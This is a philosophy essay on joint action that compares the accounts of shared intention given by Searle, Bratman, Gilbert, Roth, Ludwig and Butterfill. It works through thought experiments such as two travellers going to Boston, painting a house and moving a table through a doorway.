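Tuomela and Miller could reply that the graduates aren't doing their "part", because a part is a contribution to something that people do jointly. Searle objects that this would make the analysis circular, since it would use the idea of joint action to explain joint action. Tuomela later said that he had never meant to build cooperative intentions out of ordinary ones, only to show how the elements of a cooperative intention are related. That makes the circularity less damaging, but it also means that the analysis can't explain what the graduates would have to add to their individual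 intentions to start cooperating.

In Searle's second version of the story, the graduates meet on graduation day and make a pact to help humanity by each pursuing his own selfish interests. Searle thinks that they then act jointly because of this pact, even though each may go on to run the same business in the same way as in the first version.

The second version is weaker evidence for Kaufmann than it may seem. The graduates become partners by agreeing on something in advance, but they had distal intentions in the first version too, perhaps for their whole careers. The pact connects intentions that were previously separate. It doesn't divide the work among the graduates, since each is still instructed to look after himself.

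### We-intentions

Searle's explanation is that people who act jointly have "we-intentions", attitudes they would express by saying "we intend to do this" or "we are doing this". In *Collective Intentions and Actions* (Searle, 2010), a reprint of the 1990 essay, he describes such intentions as "primitive phenomena", meaning that we can't analyse them into intentions of the form "I intend". According to Ludwig, Searle thinks this remains true even if we add beliefs about what other people intend.

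A person's own contribution comes from the we-intention. In one of Searle's examples, Jones stirs a hollandaise sauce while Smith pours in the ingredients. If Jones had just noticed Smith pouring and taken the opportunity to stir, they wouldn't be cooperating. When they are cooperating, Jones intends to stir as part of their making the sauce. On Searle's account, people take on complementary roles because they already intend the whole activity as "ours". The same explanation covers the dancers, who all do the same thing.

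Searle doesn't believe in group minds, so he locates each we-intention in one person's head. This means someone can have a we-intention without a partner. A man who thinks he is helping to push a stalled car has one even if the person beside him is only stretching his calves, or is a hallucination. Acting jointly must therefore require more than each person having a we-intention.

Ludwig uses a story about three inmates of institutions for the criminally insane to show that acting together intentionally takes much more than a common goal. Jules, Jim and Jill each dream that an angel orders them to help blow up the Golden Gate Bridge with partners whose names they must not know. Jules believes his task is to mine the north tower, Jim believes his is the south tower, and Jill believes hers is the middle of the span. They escape, plant their explosives and, by coincidence, set them off at the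 same time. They destroy the bridge, but they do not intentionally do it together.

All three bombers have distal intentions, their roles complement each other, and each thinks of the plan as shared. The story is far-fetched, but it shows that these conditions are not jointly sufficient for cooperation. The bombers' roles fit together by accident, and none of them could have changed course in response to the others.

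Ludwig also doubts that we-intentions are a special kind of attitude. Suppose you are pushing a car and a passer-by joins in. You now believe that he is helping, and you intend to push the car with him. It seems odd to say that a different type of mental state has replaced your old intention. Ludwig would rather explain the change by the content of your intention, and he thinks that calling the attitude "collective" doesn't explain it. Searle could reply that "with him" already assumes cooperation, so Ludwig still has to say what the phrase means without relying on that idea.

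### Does the plan have to come first?

In most of these pairs, the people who act jointly planned to do so beforehand. The accomplices had an agreement, the dancers had a choreographer, and the friends decided to paint the bridge before they started. This might suggest that planning ahead is what makes their activity joint.

But the strangers at the bridge can plan as much as the friends do. Each might spend months saving for paint and arranging time off work, but they would still be painting separately, like the joggers who had each decided the night before to run in the park.

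People can also start acting jointly with hardly any planning. Nobody had arranged for the passer-by to help with the car. Gilbert thinks that Sue and Jack would probably be walking together as soon as he asked to join her and she said she would like some company. Bratman adds the examples of people who meet by accident and walk together very briefly, and of an audience that spontaneously applauds an outstanding performance. The applause is a weaker example, because it is hard to tell from the applause of people who each clap independently.

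A defender of Kaufmann's view could point out that Jack's question comes before the walk, so he and Sue do settle on something in advance, if only by a few seconds. The defender could also say that a short walk isn't *structured* cooperation. The car is a harder case for this view. If it is too heavy for one person, the two people have to time their efforts, and they may divide the work on the spot, with one steering while the other pushes. That takes a word or a gesture, which we could call a very short plan. But if a plan that short is enough, it seems that the two people must settle the matter between them but needn't do so early.

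### Doubts about the examples

All these lessons depend on readers agreeing about which cases are joint, and Butterfill and Sinigaglia have found that people often disagree. In the first case of one pair, two hunters from villages on opposite sides of a mountain track the same bear without knowing about each other. Both shoot when it comes into view, and the two shots together kill the bear, though neither would have been fatal alone. In the second case, two friends from a city hide in a tree and kill a bear with two shots in the same way. Butterfill and Sinigaglia expected people to say that only the friends acted jointly, but when they presented such cases, some researchers insisted that the villagers did too.

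They once thought these dissenters had missed the point, but changed their minds after long conversations. The cases that nearly everyone agrees about are too easy to help decide between rival theories, and the cases that could help are too controversial to be strong evidence. Butterfill had already accepted in 2016 that pairs of contrasting cases aren't decisive. The two cases in a pair may also differ in the degree or kind of joint action they involve, rather than in whether they involve it at all.

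The disagreement weakens the negative lessons less than the positive theories. Someone who says the strangers at the bridge act jointly must still admit that the friends, unlike the strangers, would respond to each other's difficulties. We can investigate that difference without deciding whose actions to call "joint".

### Collective goals

Butterfill and Sinigaglia propose an account that doesn't mention intentions. They start with how we talk about groups of things. If tiny leaves fell from a tree, each leaf fell, but if tiny leaves blocked a drain, probably no single leaf blocked it, and the leaves did so collectively. Several actions can likewise have a goal collectively. A patient vandal might drop one cigarette butt into a drain every day, counting on the butts to block it eventually. Blocking the drain is the goal of all these actions taken together.

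When several people's actions have a goal in this way, it is a collective goal. Butterfill and Sinigaglia hold that a collective goal requires some "state, structure or situation" that coordinates all the actions in a way that would normally help bring about the outcome. On their Collective Goal Account, people act jointly when their actions have a collective goal, and otherwise act in parallel.

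This sorts most of the cases as expected. The two friends in the tree coordinate their hunting, and the friends at the bridge coordinate too, but the villagers and the strangers at the bridge do not. Two people who happen to walk to a metro station side by side don't even aim at a single outcome, since one could fail to arrive and the other would still get where she was going.

The account doesn't specify what coordinates the activity. A plan made months ahead could do so, but fungus-farming ants and foraging honey bees may rely on scent marks and other signals. Distal intentions are therefore only one possible cause of joint action, though Kaufmann could limit her claim to a more demanding kind of cooperation.

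But the account may include too much. Pedestrians on Fifth Avenue adjust to each other in a way that normally prevents collisions, so avoiding collisions looks like a collective goal of their movements. And if Adam Smith was right, market prices coordinate the graduates' businesses in a way that normally helps humanity, which the graduates also want. Critics could say the account leaves out cooperation or commitment, and Butterfill and Sinigaglia accept that it may be incomplete.

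They propose to settle such objections by looking for the mechanisms that produce each feature. If the processes that let people have collective goals also produced commitment, that would be a reason to add commitment to the account. If collective goals and commitment depended on clearly separate processes, there might be more than one kind of joint action, and distal intentions could be essential to one kind but not to another.

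## Two people travelling together: Bratman's account of interlocking plans

Unlike the strangers, the friends at the bridge would notice if one of them gave up. Bratman explains such differences by saying that the friends share an intention. Each of Searle's we-intentions belongs to one person, who may be wrong about having a partner, whereas a shared intention in Bratman's sense consists of connected plans in the minds of two or more people. It does for them together what an intention does for one person. The course notes *Bratman on Shared Intentional Action* give the example of two people who intend to cook dinner together. Because of this intention, they bring ingredients and tools that go together and prepare things in the right order. They may bargain about what to cook, but they take it for granted that they will cook.

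Bratman restricts the account to small groups in which nobody has authority over the others. It covers two friends going to New York, but not a school trip with a teacher in charge or an orchestra with a conductor. It probably also excludes Searle's dancers, who follow a choreographer.

### Five conditions for a shared intention

In Bratman's 2022 version, the trip to Boston has two travellers. Call them Ann and Ben. They share an intention to travel there together if they meet five conditions:

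1. Joint content: each intends that the two of them travel to Boston together.
2. Interlocking: each intends that they do so partly by way of the other's intention that they do.
3. Mesh and responsiveness: each intends that they travel by way of sub-plans that fit together, and by responding to each other along the way.
4. Persistence interdependence: each will keep the intention if, but only if, the other does, other things equal.
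5. Openness: all this is largely out in the open, so that each is in a position to know it.

Bratman gives "travel together" a thin meaning here, one that covers even two strangers on the same plane. But a stranger in the next seat normally expects, without intending, that he and Ann will both get to Boston. If she missed the flight, he wouldn't look for another way to get her there. In his 2008 paper, Bratman says the same of the stranger on Fifth Avenue, who might even be hoping for a chance to hold up the person beside him.

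Interlocking excludes a case in which Ann intends to get them both to Boston by throwing Ben into the trunk of her car. They would arrive together, as she intends, but Ben's intention would play no part in getting them there. In a similar case from 2008, two people each intend that they go for a walk, and each plans to do this by twisting the other's arm. The gangsters who walk each other along at gunpoint are harder to exclude, since a man with a gun at his back does decide to walk. Each gangster may therefore be relying on the other's intention, even though he produced that intention with a threat. But they seem to lack any intention to fit their plans together.

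Sub-plans mesh when they can all be carried out together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two people who each intend that they paint a house, but one plans to paint it green all over and the other purple all over. Bratman doesn't require them to have already agreed on a colour, only that each intend their sub-plans to mesh. They could share an intention while still arguing about the colour if both mean to settle it, but not if each plans to get up early and use his own paint. In Bratman's example, someone lacks this intention when he wants to go to New York with a friend, knows that the friend intends to drive, and plans to trick him into taking the train.

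On Bratman's account, people cooperate only if their responses to each other serve the joint activity. Two soldiers fighting to the death respond to each other's moves, but neither is trying to further the fight as a joint activity.

The travellers' intentions may depend on each other because, for example, neither would enjoy the trip alone, each needs the other's help to board the plane, or they have exchanged promises. Requiring this dependence excludes a traveller who would keep planning a trip for two after learning that his companion had lost interest. The requirement applies only to keeping an intention, because if each person could form the intention only after the other had, neither could ever form it.

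Openness matters because people can't plan together how to carry out an intention they don't know they share. Ludwig, in *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, describes four neighbours whose apartments open onto a courtyard. Each has chosen the national anthem for an audition and knows that the other three practise it at six o'clock with their windows open. Each decides to sing along so that all four sing it together, unaware that the others have the same idea. They sing it together, but not intentionally. Their intentions don't interlock either, because none relies on the others' intentions that all four sing together.

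Bratman has revised these conditions several times. His 1992 paper described "shared cooperative activity", which *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity* (Hoffman, 2003) summarises as mutual responsiveness, commitment to the joint activity and commitment to mutual support. His 1993 account of shared intention required only the joint content, interlocking and mesh, and common knowledge of these. He added persistence interdependence in 1997 and later made mutual responsiveness part of what each person intends. In 2008 he listed a disposition to help as a separate condition, but in 2022 he treated it as following from the others. The biggest change is that he offered the conditions as both necessary and sufficient in 1992, but since 1997 has claimed only that they are sufficient.

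### Why a fellow traveller helps with the luggage

Bratman wants to show that people with such intentions will tend to cooperate if they merely follow the norms of individual planning, chiefly means-end coherence and consistency. Suppose Ann knows that Ben can't get his luggage to the gate alone. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Ann intends that she and Ben travel together, partly by way of Ben's own intention. Ben's getting onto the plane is therefore part of what she intends.
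2. She believes that he won't get onto the plane unless someone helps him with his luggage.
3. Means-end coherence requires her to find means to what she intends, so she is under rational pressure to help him.
4. Consistency requires her to avoid anything that would stop Ben from doing his part, such as running ahead with the only luggage trolley.
5. She knows that Ben will, other things equal, keep his intention as long as she keeps hers. She can therefore expect his plans to stay in place, and has to work with them to carry out her own.

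The same argument applies to Ben. It would not apply to someone who merely expected a companion on the plane, because people need to find means only to what they intend. Bratman gives the example of an awkward guest who believes he will offend someone at a party but has no reason to look for a way to do it. If Ann had planned only her own trip and predicted that Ben would be on board, she could leave him with his suitcases without incoherence.

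The travellers don't need the same reasons for going. The argument for helping with the luggage would be the same even if Ann were visiting her sister and Ben wanted to see a baseball game. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of legislators from rival parties who pass a law together, although each side finds the other's reasons unacceptable.

Bratman's argument depends largely on what he includes in the intentions at the start. As he acknowledges, planning norms put pressure on Ann to help Ben only because Ben's part in the trip is already one of her ends. He claims that the step from planning alone to acting together requires no new kind of attitude or norm. He doesn't claim that anyone who can plan a trip alone will therefore carry a friend's bags, and he allows that there may be creatures that plan their own lives well but never share an intention.

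The pressure to help is also limited. Bratman expects at least a minimal willingness to help when doing so isn't too burdensome. Ann could escape the pressure by giving up the trip. Under the norm of stability, she shouldn't reconsider the trip without new information, but discovering that Ben has packed four suitcases gives her new information.

### Painting a house

Ann and Ben's trip is mostly planned once they have their tickets, so a longer project better shows how two people fill in a partial plan. Suppose they decide in April to paint their house together in June, but haven't yet settled the colour, the dates or who will do what.

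Ann wants the house painted green and Ben wants it purple. Since each intends that their sub-plans mesh, each has a reason to settle the colour before buying any paint. They might agree on green walls and a purple door. That decision then limits later ones. For example, Ben has to turn down a discount on twenty litres of purple paint, because the door needs much less.

Ann and Ben own one ladder and Ben dislikes heights, so Ann paints the upper walls and he paints the lower ones. Neither has to know everything about the other's plan. Ann needs to know where Ben will be working so that she doesn't drip on his fresh paint, but she doesn't need to know which brush he will use.

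On the second day Ben falls behind, because the old paint on the lower walls is flaking and he has to scrape it off first. Ann finishes the upper walls, which were her share, but she intends that the two of them paint the house. She therefore has to look for a means to that end, perhaps scraping alongside him, fetching a better tool or suggesting another weekend. Someone who had intended only to paint the upper walls could go home. Ann also has a reason not to paint the lower walls secretly at night, because that would get the house painted but bypass Ben's plan to do his part.

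If Ben gives up altogether, Ann's intention that they paint the house together will normally lapse too. She may still want the house to be green and form a new intention to finish painting it alone.

Ludwig uses another pair of house painters to ask how closely sub-plans have to fit. Sue and Jake agree to paint half a house each, starting on opposite sides and working clockwise. They misunderstand each other slightly, and Jake starts farther round than Sue expects. Each paints until reaching the place where the other began. Their plans don't mesh completely, but they still seem to paint the house together intentionally. Ludwig concludes that a shared intention needs a margin for error.

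However, a partial fit isn't always enough. Ludwig imagines two mafia men from rival families in Miami, each under orders to kidnap the other and take him to New York. Each knows the other plans to invite him to a deserted lot and put him in the trunk of a car. Their plans fit perfectly until they reach the lot, but they don't share an intention to go to New York. Ludwig suggests that, roughly, partners must intend to agree about their roles when the time comes to act, but he leaves open how to make this precise.

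### Compatible plans and different roles

Kaufmann adopts Bratman's idea of individual intentions with meshing sub-plans. She also says that distal intentions "ensure complementarity among participants' roles, rather than mere parallel activity". Bratman's conditions don't support that claim as it stands, because compatible sub-plans needn't be different. On the way to Boston, Ann and Ben each buy a ticket, board the plane and sit down. If the couple had two ladders, each could paint one side of the house from top to bottom, and they would still have a shared intention even though their roles were the same.

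Two people's sub-plans can conflict. If one friend intends to drive to New York and the other intends to take the train, at least one of them will have to change plans for them to travel together.

The intention to mesh pushes people to divide the work when the task calls for it. With only one ladder, Ann and Ben can't both start on the upper walls. Gilbert gives the example of two people whose goal is to paint a spare room with a single coat. Once one of them has painted a wall, it would be inappropriate for the other to paint it again. So a weaker version of Kaufmann's claim is plausible: people with a shared plan tend to find complementary roles when the task requires them, and to rearrange those roles when they no longer work. On this version, the task partly explains why people take complementary roles.

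Kaufmann also says that distal intentions are "required for structuring and sustaining coordinated action". Bratman's account can't establish this, because he offers only sufficient conditions. If two people have the intentions he describes, and these function properly, they will normally act together. It doesn't follow that everyone who acts together has such intentions. Bratman calls his approach a "strategy of sufficiency" and allows that a shared intention might take other forms. Butterfill goes further and argues that some cases of shared intention can be reduced to individual intentions, while others require a different kind of account.

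More broadly, Bratman tentatively concludes that the capacity for planning best explains how humans organise both their own lives and their small-scale cooperation. This is a claim about what humans are generally able to do, so it is compatible with the possibility that people may sometimes cooperate without a plan.

Bratman's conditions also don't require the intentions to form at any particular time, and people who meet by accident and walk together may have formed theirs only seconds earlier. Even if the conditions were necessary for cooperation, we would need a further argument to show that people must decide to cooperate well in advance.

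One of Ludwig's examples suggests where such an argument might work. A team of saboteurs agree not to contact each other during their mission, to reduce the risk of discovery. Because none of them can respond to what the others are doing, their parts will fit together only by luck or because of something they settled beforehand. Ludwig's three bombers at the Golden Gate Bridge could not respond to each other either, but they had no agreement, and their success was a coincidence. Distal intentions therefore seem to matter most when partners have to act out of each other's sight, and less when they can watch each other and adjust.

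Ludwig uses cases like this to argue that some of Bratman's conditions aren't necessary for shared intention. In an emergency, several people might have interlocking intentions but little confidence that the others will keep theirs, and each person's intention might not depend on the others' persisting. If they succeed in the way they intended, they still seem to have acted together intentionally. Ludwig compares adding the extra conditions to requiring that everyone wear an orange hat, though he grants that beliefs about one another's persistence, unlike hats, help to keep the intentions stable. If he is right, people can share an intention without persistence interdependence, though it helps to explain why joint projects last.

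### Can one person intend what two people do?

Ann can decide what she will do, but Ben also has a say in whether they travel together. David Velleman argued that this makes it hard to see how she can *intend* that they do. To intend something is to settle it, and if Ann alone settles whether they both go, the decision isn't shared.

Bratman replies that people can intend things that depend partly on factors outside their control, as long as they can predict those factors reasonably well. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of someone who intends to work on a tan at the beach this afternoon because the forecast is good. Ann has better grounds for confidence than a forecast because, given persistence interdependence, keeping her intention helps sustain Ben's, and the two intentions together will normally lead to the trip. Ben can reason the same way about her, and both can be right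 while each keeps control over their own decision.

We often predict what people will freely do, and Ben is no less free because Ann can rely on him, so predicting his decision need not be disrespectful. The appeal to prediction is less helpful before they have agreed. If Ann has no idea whether Ben wants to go to Boston, she can hope that they will go, or intend to ask him, but she isn't yet in a position to intend that they go. An invitation and a "yes" usually solve this problem.

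Velleman's own solution is to make the intentions conditional. Ann intends to go if Ben has the same intention, and Ben intends to go if Ann does. Critics object that this may not settle anything, because both could stay at home without breaking either resolution. Other philosophers suggest that each person intends only his or her own part. But a man whose part in a walk is to keep a certain pace could intend to do that and also to trip his companion. Bratman's version avoids this, because the companion's walking is part of what the man intends.

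A related objection is that "we" and "together" already assume the cooperation that Bratman wants to explain. He answers that "we" can simply refer to Ann and Ben as two individuals, or to a group that we can identify without mentioning cooperation. If a plane crashes near a park, someone might intend that the people in this part of the park run towards it. Similarly, the thin sense of "travel together" describes the activity without assuming cooperation. For activities that seem cooperative by definition, such as having a conversation, Bratman borrows a suggestion from Christopher Kutz. People could first share intentions about simple activities that we can describe neutrally, and then use the resulting idea of acting together in more complex intentions. Bratman's reply answers the charge of circularity for walks and trips, but for conversations it works only if people can build up the more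 complex intentions in this way.

### Gilbert's joint commitment and the Ayn Rand quartet

If Ann abandons Ben at the airport without a good reason, Bratman can say that she is irrational, given what she intended. Many people would say that she has wronged Ben, and Gilbert thinks a theory of acting together should explain why.

In Gilbert's 2022 example, José and Marta are walking to the bank together when José announces that he is going home. Marta, unlike a bystander, is in a position to demand that he keep walking. Gilbert also holds that José can't withdraw without fault unless Marta agrees. This requirement would be hard to explain if their walk were made up of individual intentions, since people can normally change their own intentions without asking anyone.

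Gilbert explains this by a joint commitment. In the basic case, two people form one when each openly expresses readiness to be committed together with the other, and both know this. They then ought to act so that together they resemble a single person with the goal they committed to. Neither can cancel the commitment alone. Because both made it, each has the standing to demand that the other act on it. According to Gilbert, two people act together when each acts to promote a goal in light of their joint commitment to it.

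On Gilbert's account, people can act together without the intentions Bratman starts from. After agreeing to walk to the bank, José might privately plan to complain of a sore knee halfway, while Marta plans to start a quarrel so that they turn back. Gilbert thinks getting to the bank is still their collective goal and gives them both a reason to keep walking for now. If so, neither needs a distal intention to reach the bank. Bratman replies that José and Marta's intentions would explain why their walk breaks down, but not how they coordinate it. In Kaufmann's terms, the agreement might give them a shared goal, but the structure of their activity would be fragile.

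Bratman denies that people acting together must have obligations to each other. In one of his examples, two admirers of Ayn Rand sing a duet without any such obligations, and in 2022 he imagines a string quartet of such admirers. The cellist still fits her part to the viola's because she intends that they play the piece by way of meshing sub-plans and mutual responsiveness, and the others do the same. Bratman concludes that the players' intentions and skill explain their coordination, whether or not they have obligations. He also doubts that people have such obligations when they commit torture together, or when one has forced or deceived the other into taking part.

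Gilbert has answers to both kinds of case. Her rule about withdrawing applies only if the partners have no special understanding. In her example, Patty and Fred meet on Fifth Avenue and walk together on the understanding that they will do so only as long as it suits them both, so Patty may stop whenever she likes. The quartet could have a similar understanding. As for wrongdoers, Gilbert says the obligations she has in mind aren't moral ones. A robber may have the standing to demand that his accomplice drive the car, even though he shouldn't make the demand and the accomplice shouldn't comply.

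These answers make it difficult to find a clear counterexample to Gilbert's view, though Kopec and Miller (2018), in *Shared Intention Is Not Joint Commitment*, offer what they consider straightforward ones. The quartet example is more effective against the idea that obligations coordinate the players' actions. The cellist adjusts her timing from one bar to the next, and knowing that the others could rebuke her wouldn't tell her when to come in. However, Gilbert can explain more simply why the viola player in particular is entitled to complain if the cellist walks out, whereas Bratman has to add a moral principle, such as one against letting people down after encouraging them to rely on you.

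The two theories are compatible in many everyday cases. If Ann and Ben have promised each other that they will go to Boston, the promise gives each a reason to continue as long as the other does. Bratman thinks this is one way their intentions can become interdependent.

### Roth on acting on another person's intention

Roth (2004), in *Shared Agency and Contralateral Commitments*, agrees with Gilbert that partners have a special standing towards each other, but prefers the term "commitment" because "obligation" may be too strong. If Jack walks too fast for Sue, her complaint is part of their walking together. Someone putting up a shelf might similarly tell herself that a screw goes in the other hole. A bystander making the same complaint would be commenting from outside.

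Roth thinks theories that start with separate individuals make cooperation look too wary. If each person only responds to what the other is likely to do, two people going for a walk must start with something like "I'll go if you will", as if they were "negotiating an end to hostilities". He proposes that partners can act directly on each other's intentions, much as people act on their own. If Ann decided yesterday to take the nine o'clock flight, she can start packing today without treating that decision as evidence about what she will do. Roth thinks that if Ben has chosen the flight for both of them, she can act on his decision in a similar way.

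Bratman can explain why Ben's choice matters to Ann without this direct connection. She intends that they travel by way of sub-plans that mesh, so ignoring his plan would make her own plans inconsistent. Roth accepts that partners should fit their plans together, but he doesn't think Ben's plans get their authority from Ann's own intention.

The disagreement is partly about who may criticise whom. Anyone who knew Ann's intentions, even a passenger in the next row, could point out that she was being inconsistent. If Ben's complaint has a special force, it must come from something other than her inconsistency. Bratman could again appeal to moral obligations, but these vary from case to case, whereas Roth thinks partners have a special standing to complain simply because they are acting together.

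Bratman emphasizes coordination, but Roth's later article *Practical Intersubjectivity and Normative Guidance* suggests that shared intentions also serve to share power among the participants. If Ann always adapted to Ben's plans and he never adapted to hers, they might be well coordinated, but Roth could say that their partnership lacked shared power.

### Too much for limited minds?

Ann's full intention is that she and Ben travel to Boston by way of his intention that they do so, which is partly about her intention, and by way of sub-plans that mesh and responses that keep the trip on course. Few people who travel together have ever had such a complicated thought.

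Bratman replies that most of this content can be implicit. Ann may consciously think only "we're going to Boston". But she is disposed to keep track of Ben's plans and respond to them, and if she notices that she has forgotten to leave him time to pack, she may react with what Bratman calls an "oh darn it!" Bratman takes these dispositions as evidence that she has the more complex intention.

This makes the account easier to test, since we can observe whether people wait, help and correct themselves. But two people who have cooked together for twenty years might do all these things out of habit, so the behaviour alone doesn't show that either has an intention about the other's intention.

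Bratman also says that his conditions are only sufficient, so other psychological mechanisms may play the same role. That protects his theory from the objection, but it leaves open how often people's cooperation depends on interlocking plans. *Cooperation, Cognition, and the Elusive Role of Joint Agency* criticises "bright line" accounts of joint agency, among which it includes Bratman's 1992 conditions. The paper argues that the abilities behind joint agency evolved piece by piece, and that we should expect to find some of them in other animals. Some of these abilities might be enough to fit two people's actions together. In parallel planning, for instance, each person plans both parts of the task and needs no plans about the other's plans.

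## Carrying a table through a doorway: fitting roles together without plans about plans

Suppose Ann and Ben have finished painting and want to get a heavy table out of a room through a narrow doorway. For each of them, when to lift, where to hold the table and which way to turn it depend on what the other does. If Ann tips her end to the left and Ben tips his to the right, they will strain against each other.

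Butterfill uses the table to compare two ways of fitting people's actions together. In interconnected planning, which Bratman's account describes, each person fits their own part to what the other plans to do, and so has two plans in mind. In parallel planning, each person separately asks how two people in their position should move the table, and arrives at a single plan that covers both ends.

Having one plan rather than two compatible ones can make a difference to Ann, even though she could always combine the two. Butterfill gives the example of someone organising a workshop and a wedding with some of the same guests. If she plans the events together, she can treat transport as a single problem and perhaps hire one bus, instead of solving the problem twice. Similarly, if Ann plans both ends of the table at once, she can consider turning the whole table on its side, which she might miss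 if she took Ben's part as fixed and planned only her own.

### How separate plans produce complementary roles

Butterfill's clearest example of a division of labour is two parents changing a nappy. Say the mother is holding the baby and the father is standing nearest the clean nappies. He has to have a clean nappy ready without letting it get dirty while she cleans the baby, so what each should do depends on the other. Each plans the whole job, and because of where they are standing, both plans give the cleaning to her and the fresh nappy to him. Their actions then fit together as follows:

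1. The mother's plan for her own actions fits her plan for the father's actions, because both belong to one plan.
2. Her plan for his actions matches his own plan for them.
3. Her actions therefore fit his, although she has not thought about his plans at all.

The two plans match if correcting each parent's picture of the other's part would not significantly change what that parent does. They don't have to be identical. The mother may expect the father to unfold the nappy on the bed when he means to do it on the table, as long as this doesn't affect how she cleans the baby.

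The parents have complementary roles that they never discussed and may have planned only seconds before. They intend to change the nappy, but neither needs an intention about the other's intention, or an intention formed well in advance.

Parallel planning works so well here because, as Butterfill's lecture *Joint Action* notes, one route for the table stands out, and so does one way of dividing the roles. Without these features, separate plans can easily diverge. Suppose Ann and Ben are standing beside the table, and one of them, no matter which, has to go through the door backwards. If each picks an arrangement at random, they will agree only half the time, and thinking harder won't help because the two arrangements are equally good.

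Plans can also diverge because the partners know different things. If Ben has seen a step on the far side of the door, he may plan to carry the table high, while Ann plans to keep it low. Each plan is sensible given what its owner knows. To foresee the problem, Ben has to think about what Ann knows and is likely to do, which again involves interconnected planning, though he could also just tell her about the step. Butterfill accepts that similar ways of planning, the constraints of the situation and trial and error will not always produce matching plans. He suggests that interconnected planning matters partly because it helps people reach matching plans when they otherwise would not.

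Another objection, which Butterfill adapts from Barry Smith, is that parallel planning makes sense only when partners could swap roles. It may suit tennis doubles, but a nurse who planned the surgeon's part of an operation would endanger the patient. Butterfill replies that people need to plan only the partner's actions that constrain their own. The nurse has to know when the surgeon will want a clamp, but not how to stitch an artery. This is a reasonable answer, but the less of the surgeon's work the nurse plans, the more she relies on predicting it, and the closer she comes to planning only her own part.

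Kiverstein and Rietveld (2021), in *Skilled we-intentionality*, think the surroundings can explain much of the coordination that philosophers attribute to plans. When movers carry a piano up a steep staircase, the stairs and the piano's weight leave them few ways to move. Kiverstein and Rietveld also describe an experiment in which people lifted planks from a conveyor belt and could touch only the ends. As the planks approached the limit of a person's arm span, people switched from lifting alone to lifting with a partner. But two people lifting a plank by its ends have little to decide, so the result fits parallel planning as well as it fits an account without planning. Kiverstein and Rietveld also allow that Bratman's account may suit cases in which people negotiate and plan before they act.

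### Planning an action that someone else will perform

Parallel planning has its own problem. If a plan consists of intentions, Ann's plan for the table seems to include intentions to do things she knows Ben will do. Bratman can say that she intends *that* they move the table and leaves Ben's part to him. But in parallel planning, she plans his part the same way she plans her own. Butterfill admits that this looks irrational, or like a confusion about whose actions are whose.

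His first step is to separate working out what to do from deciding who will do it. In *Joint Action*, a decorator arrives at a flat before the electrician. She is also a skilled electrician and needs to work around the rewiring, so she plans how the rewiring should be done. If the electrician then cancels and the owner asks her to take over, she can start without planning the job again, because her plan didn't specify who would do it. Her plan also differs from a prediction, because if she knew that the electrician always forgets the hallway, she would include that in a prediction of what he will do but not in a plan for rewiring the flat.

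The decorator example shows that people can plan a job without knowing who will do it, but until the owner asks her to take over, the decorator only has beliefs about how to do it. Ann has to act on her plan. Believing that the plan would work isn't enough to get her to lift anything, and if she intended to carry out the whole plan herself, she would be intending to do Ben's part too.

Butterfill answers that an intention can leave open who will act. A couple may decide at the start of the weekend to buy bread and clean the bath without deciding who will do which. They already have intentions, because these limit their other plans, so that neither can count on spending the afternoon in the pub. Similarly, Ann can intend that she or Ben or both of them carry out each step of moving the table. According to *The Simple View Revised*, another part of Butterfill's lectures, who acts is eventually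 "settled by the world rather than by a decision on our part". For example, Ann takes the near end because she is standing next to it.

But once Ann knows that Ben will take the far end, she seems free to make plans that would prevent her from taking it herself. Butterfill replies that partners shouldn't feel entirely free to do so. The father with the nappies stays ready to grab the baby if the mother has a sneezing fit, and Butterfill regards this readiness as a sign that they are acting together. His reply works better for nappies than for surgery, since a nurse who can't operate can hardly leave open the possibility that she will.

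In his 2016 chapter, Butterfill relies on motor representations instead of open intentions. Motor representations guide movements such as reaching and grasping. Like planning, motor processes work out means to an outcome and fit together movements that happen at different times. Similar representations occur in people who are only watching someone else act, and nobody thinks these observers are confused about whose hand is moving. Ann could therefore have a motor representation of the joint outcome, the table passing through the door. Her motor system could use it to work out movements for both ends of the table, although she would perform only her own.

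Some experimental evidence suggests that partners represent the whole of a joint action as well as its separate parts, but Butterfill offers his proposal only as a conjecture. It still faces the difficulty that one representation would have to both guide Ann's movements and predict Ben's. Butterfill thinks there is so much evidence for this double role that it must be coherent, even if philosophers have yet to explain how.

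He connects motor representations with intentions by suggesting that Ann's intention that they move the table can trigger a representation of the table's moving, without her having to reason further about how they should do it. This could explain how two people get a table through a door, but the motor system can't make arrangements in advance, such as reserving a van for next Saturday. Parallel planning therefore still needs the open intentions if it is also to cover projects that take weeks.

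### Two drivers handcuffed to one steering wheel

Butterfill thinks parallel planning captures something that Bratman's conditions for shared intention miss. He imagines Ayesha and Beatrice in a moving car, each with one wrist handcuffed to the steering wheel, and so evenly matched that neither can steer alone. Ayesha wants both of them to die and intends that they drive over a cliff, using her gun to force Beatrice to cooperate. A jolt throws the gun out of reach, but she then realises that she doesn't need it, because Beatrice also intends that they drive over the cliff. Ayesha now intends that they do so by way of both their intentions. Beatrice has been thinking the same things, and all this is common knowledge between them.

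The two women seem to meet Bratman's conditions, but to Butterfill they don't seem to be acting together as the friends in the film *Thelma and Louise* do when they drive off a cliff to escape the police. Ayesha and Beatrice each treat the other's intention as a substitute for the gun.

To explain what is missing, the lecture describes a person who keeps two areas of her life strictly apart. When she plans in one area, she treats what she will do in the other as if it were someone else's behaviour, to exploit or work around, and she never sees all her actions as parts of one plan. Ayesha and Beatrice treat each other's actions the same way. Butterfill proposes that people act together if each intends that they do something, each pursues this intention through parallel planning, and their plans match by more than accident. Someone planning both people's actions in this way would have no use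 for a gun, because pointing it at her partner would be almost like pointing it at herself to force herself to do what she already planned. The condition also excludes the gangsters who walk each other along at gunpoint.

Butterfill doesn't think the case is decisive, because one could insist that Ayesha and Beatrice are acting together. Salomone-Sehr (2023), in *How to be minimalist about shared agency*, gives some support to this reply by arguing that people can act together even when some coerce or exploit others. The example, from Bratman, is the British prisoners of war who build the bridge over the River Kwai with their Japanese captors. If the prisoners and captors are building it together, exploitation doesn't stop Ayesha and Beatrice from driving together.

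Bratman could also point out that if Beatrice's hand slipped off the wheel, Ayesha would have a reason to help her get it back, since she needs Beatrice to steer. The two women would coordinate much as partners do, and coordination is what Bratman mainly wants to explain. They lack goodwill, but rival legislators who pass a law together may lack it too.

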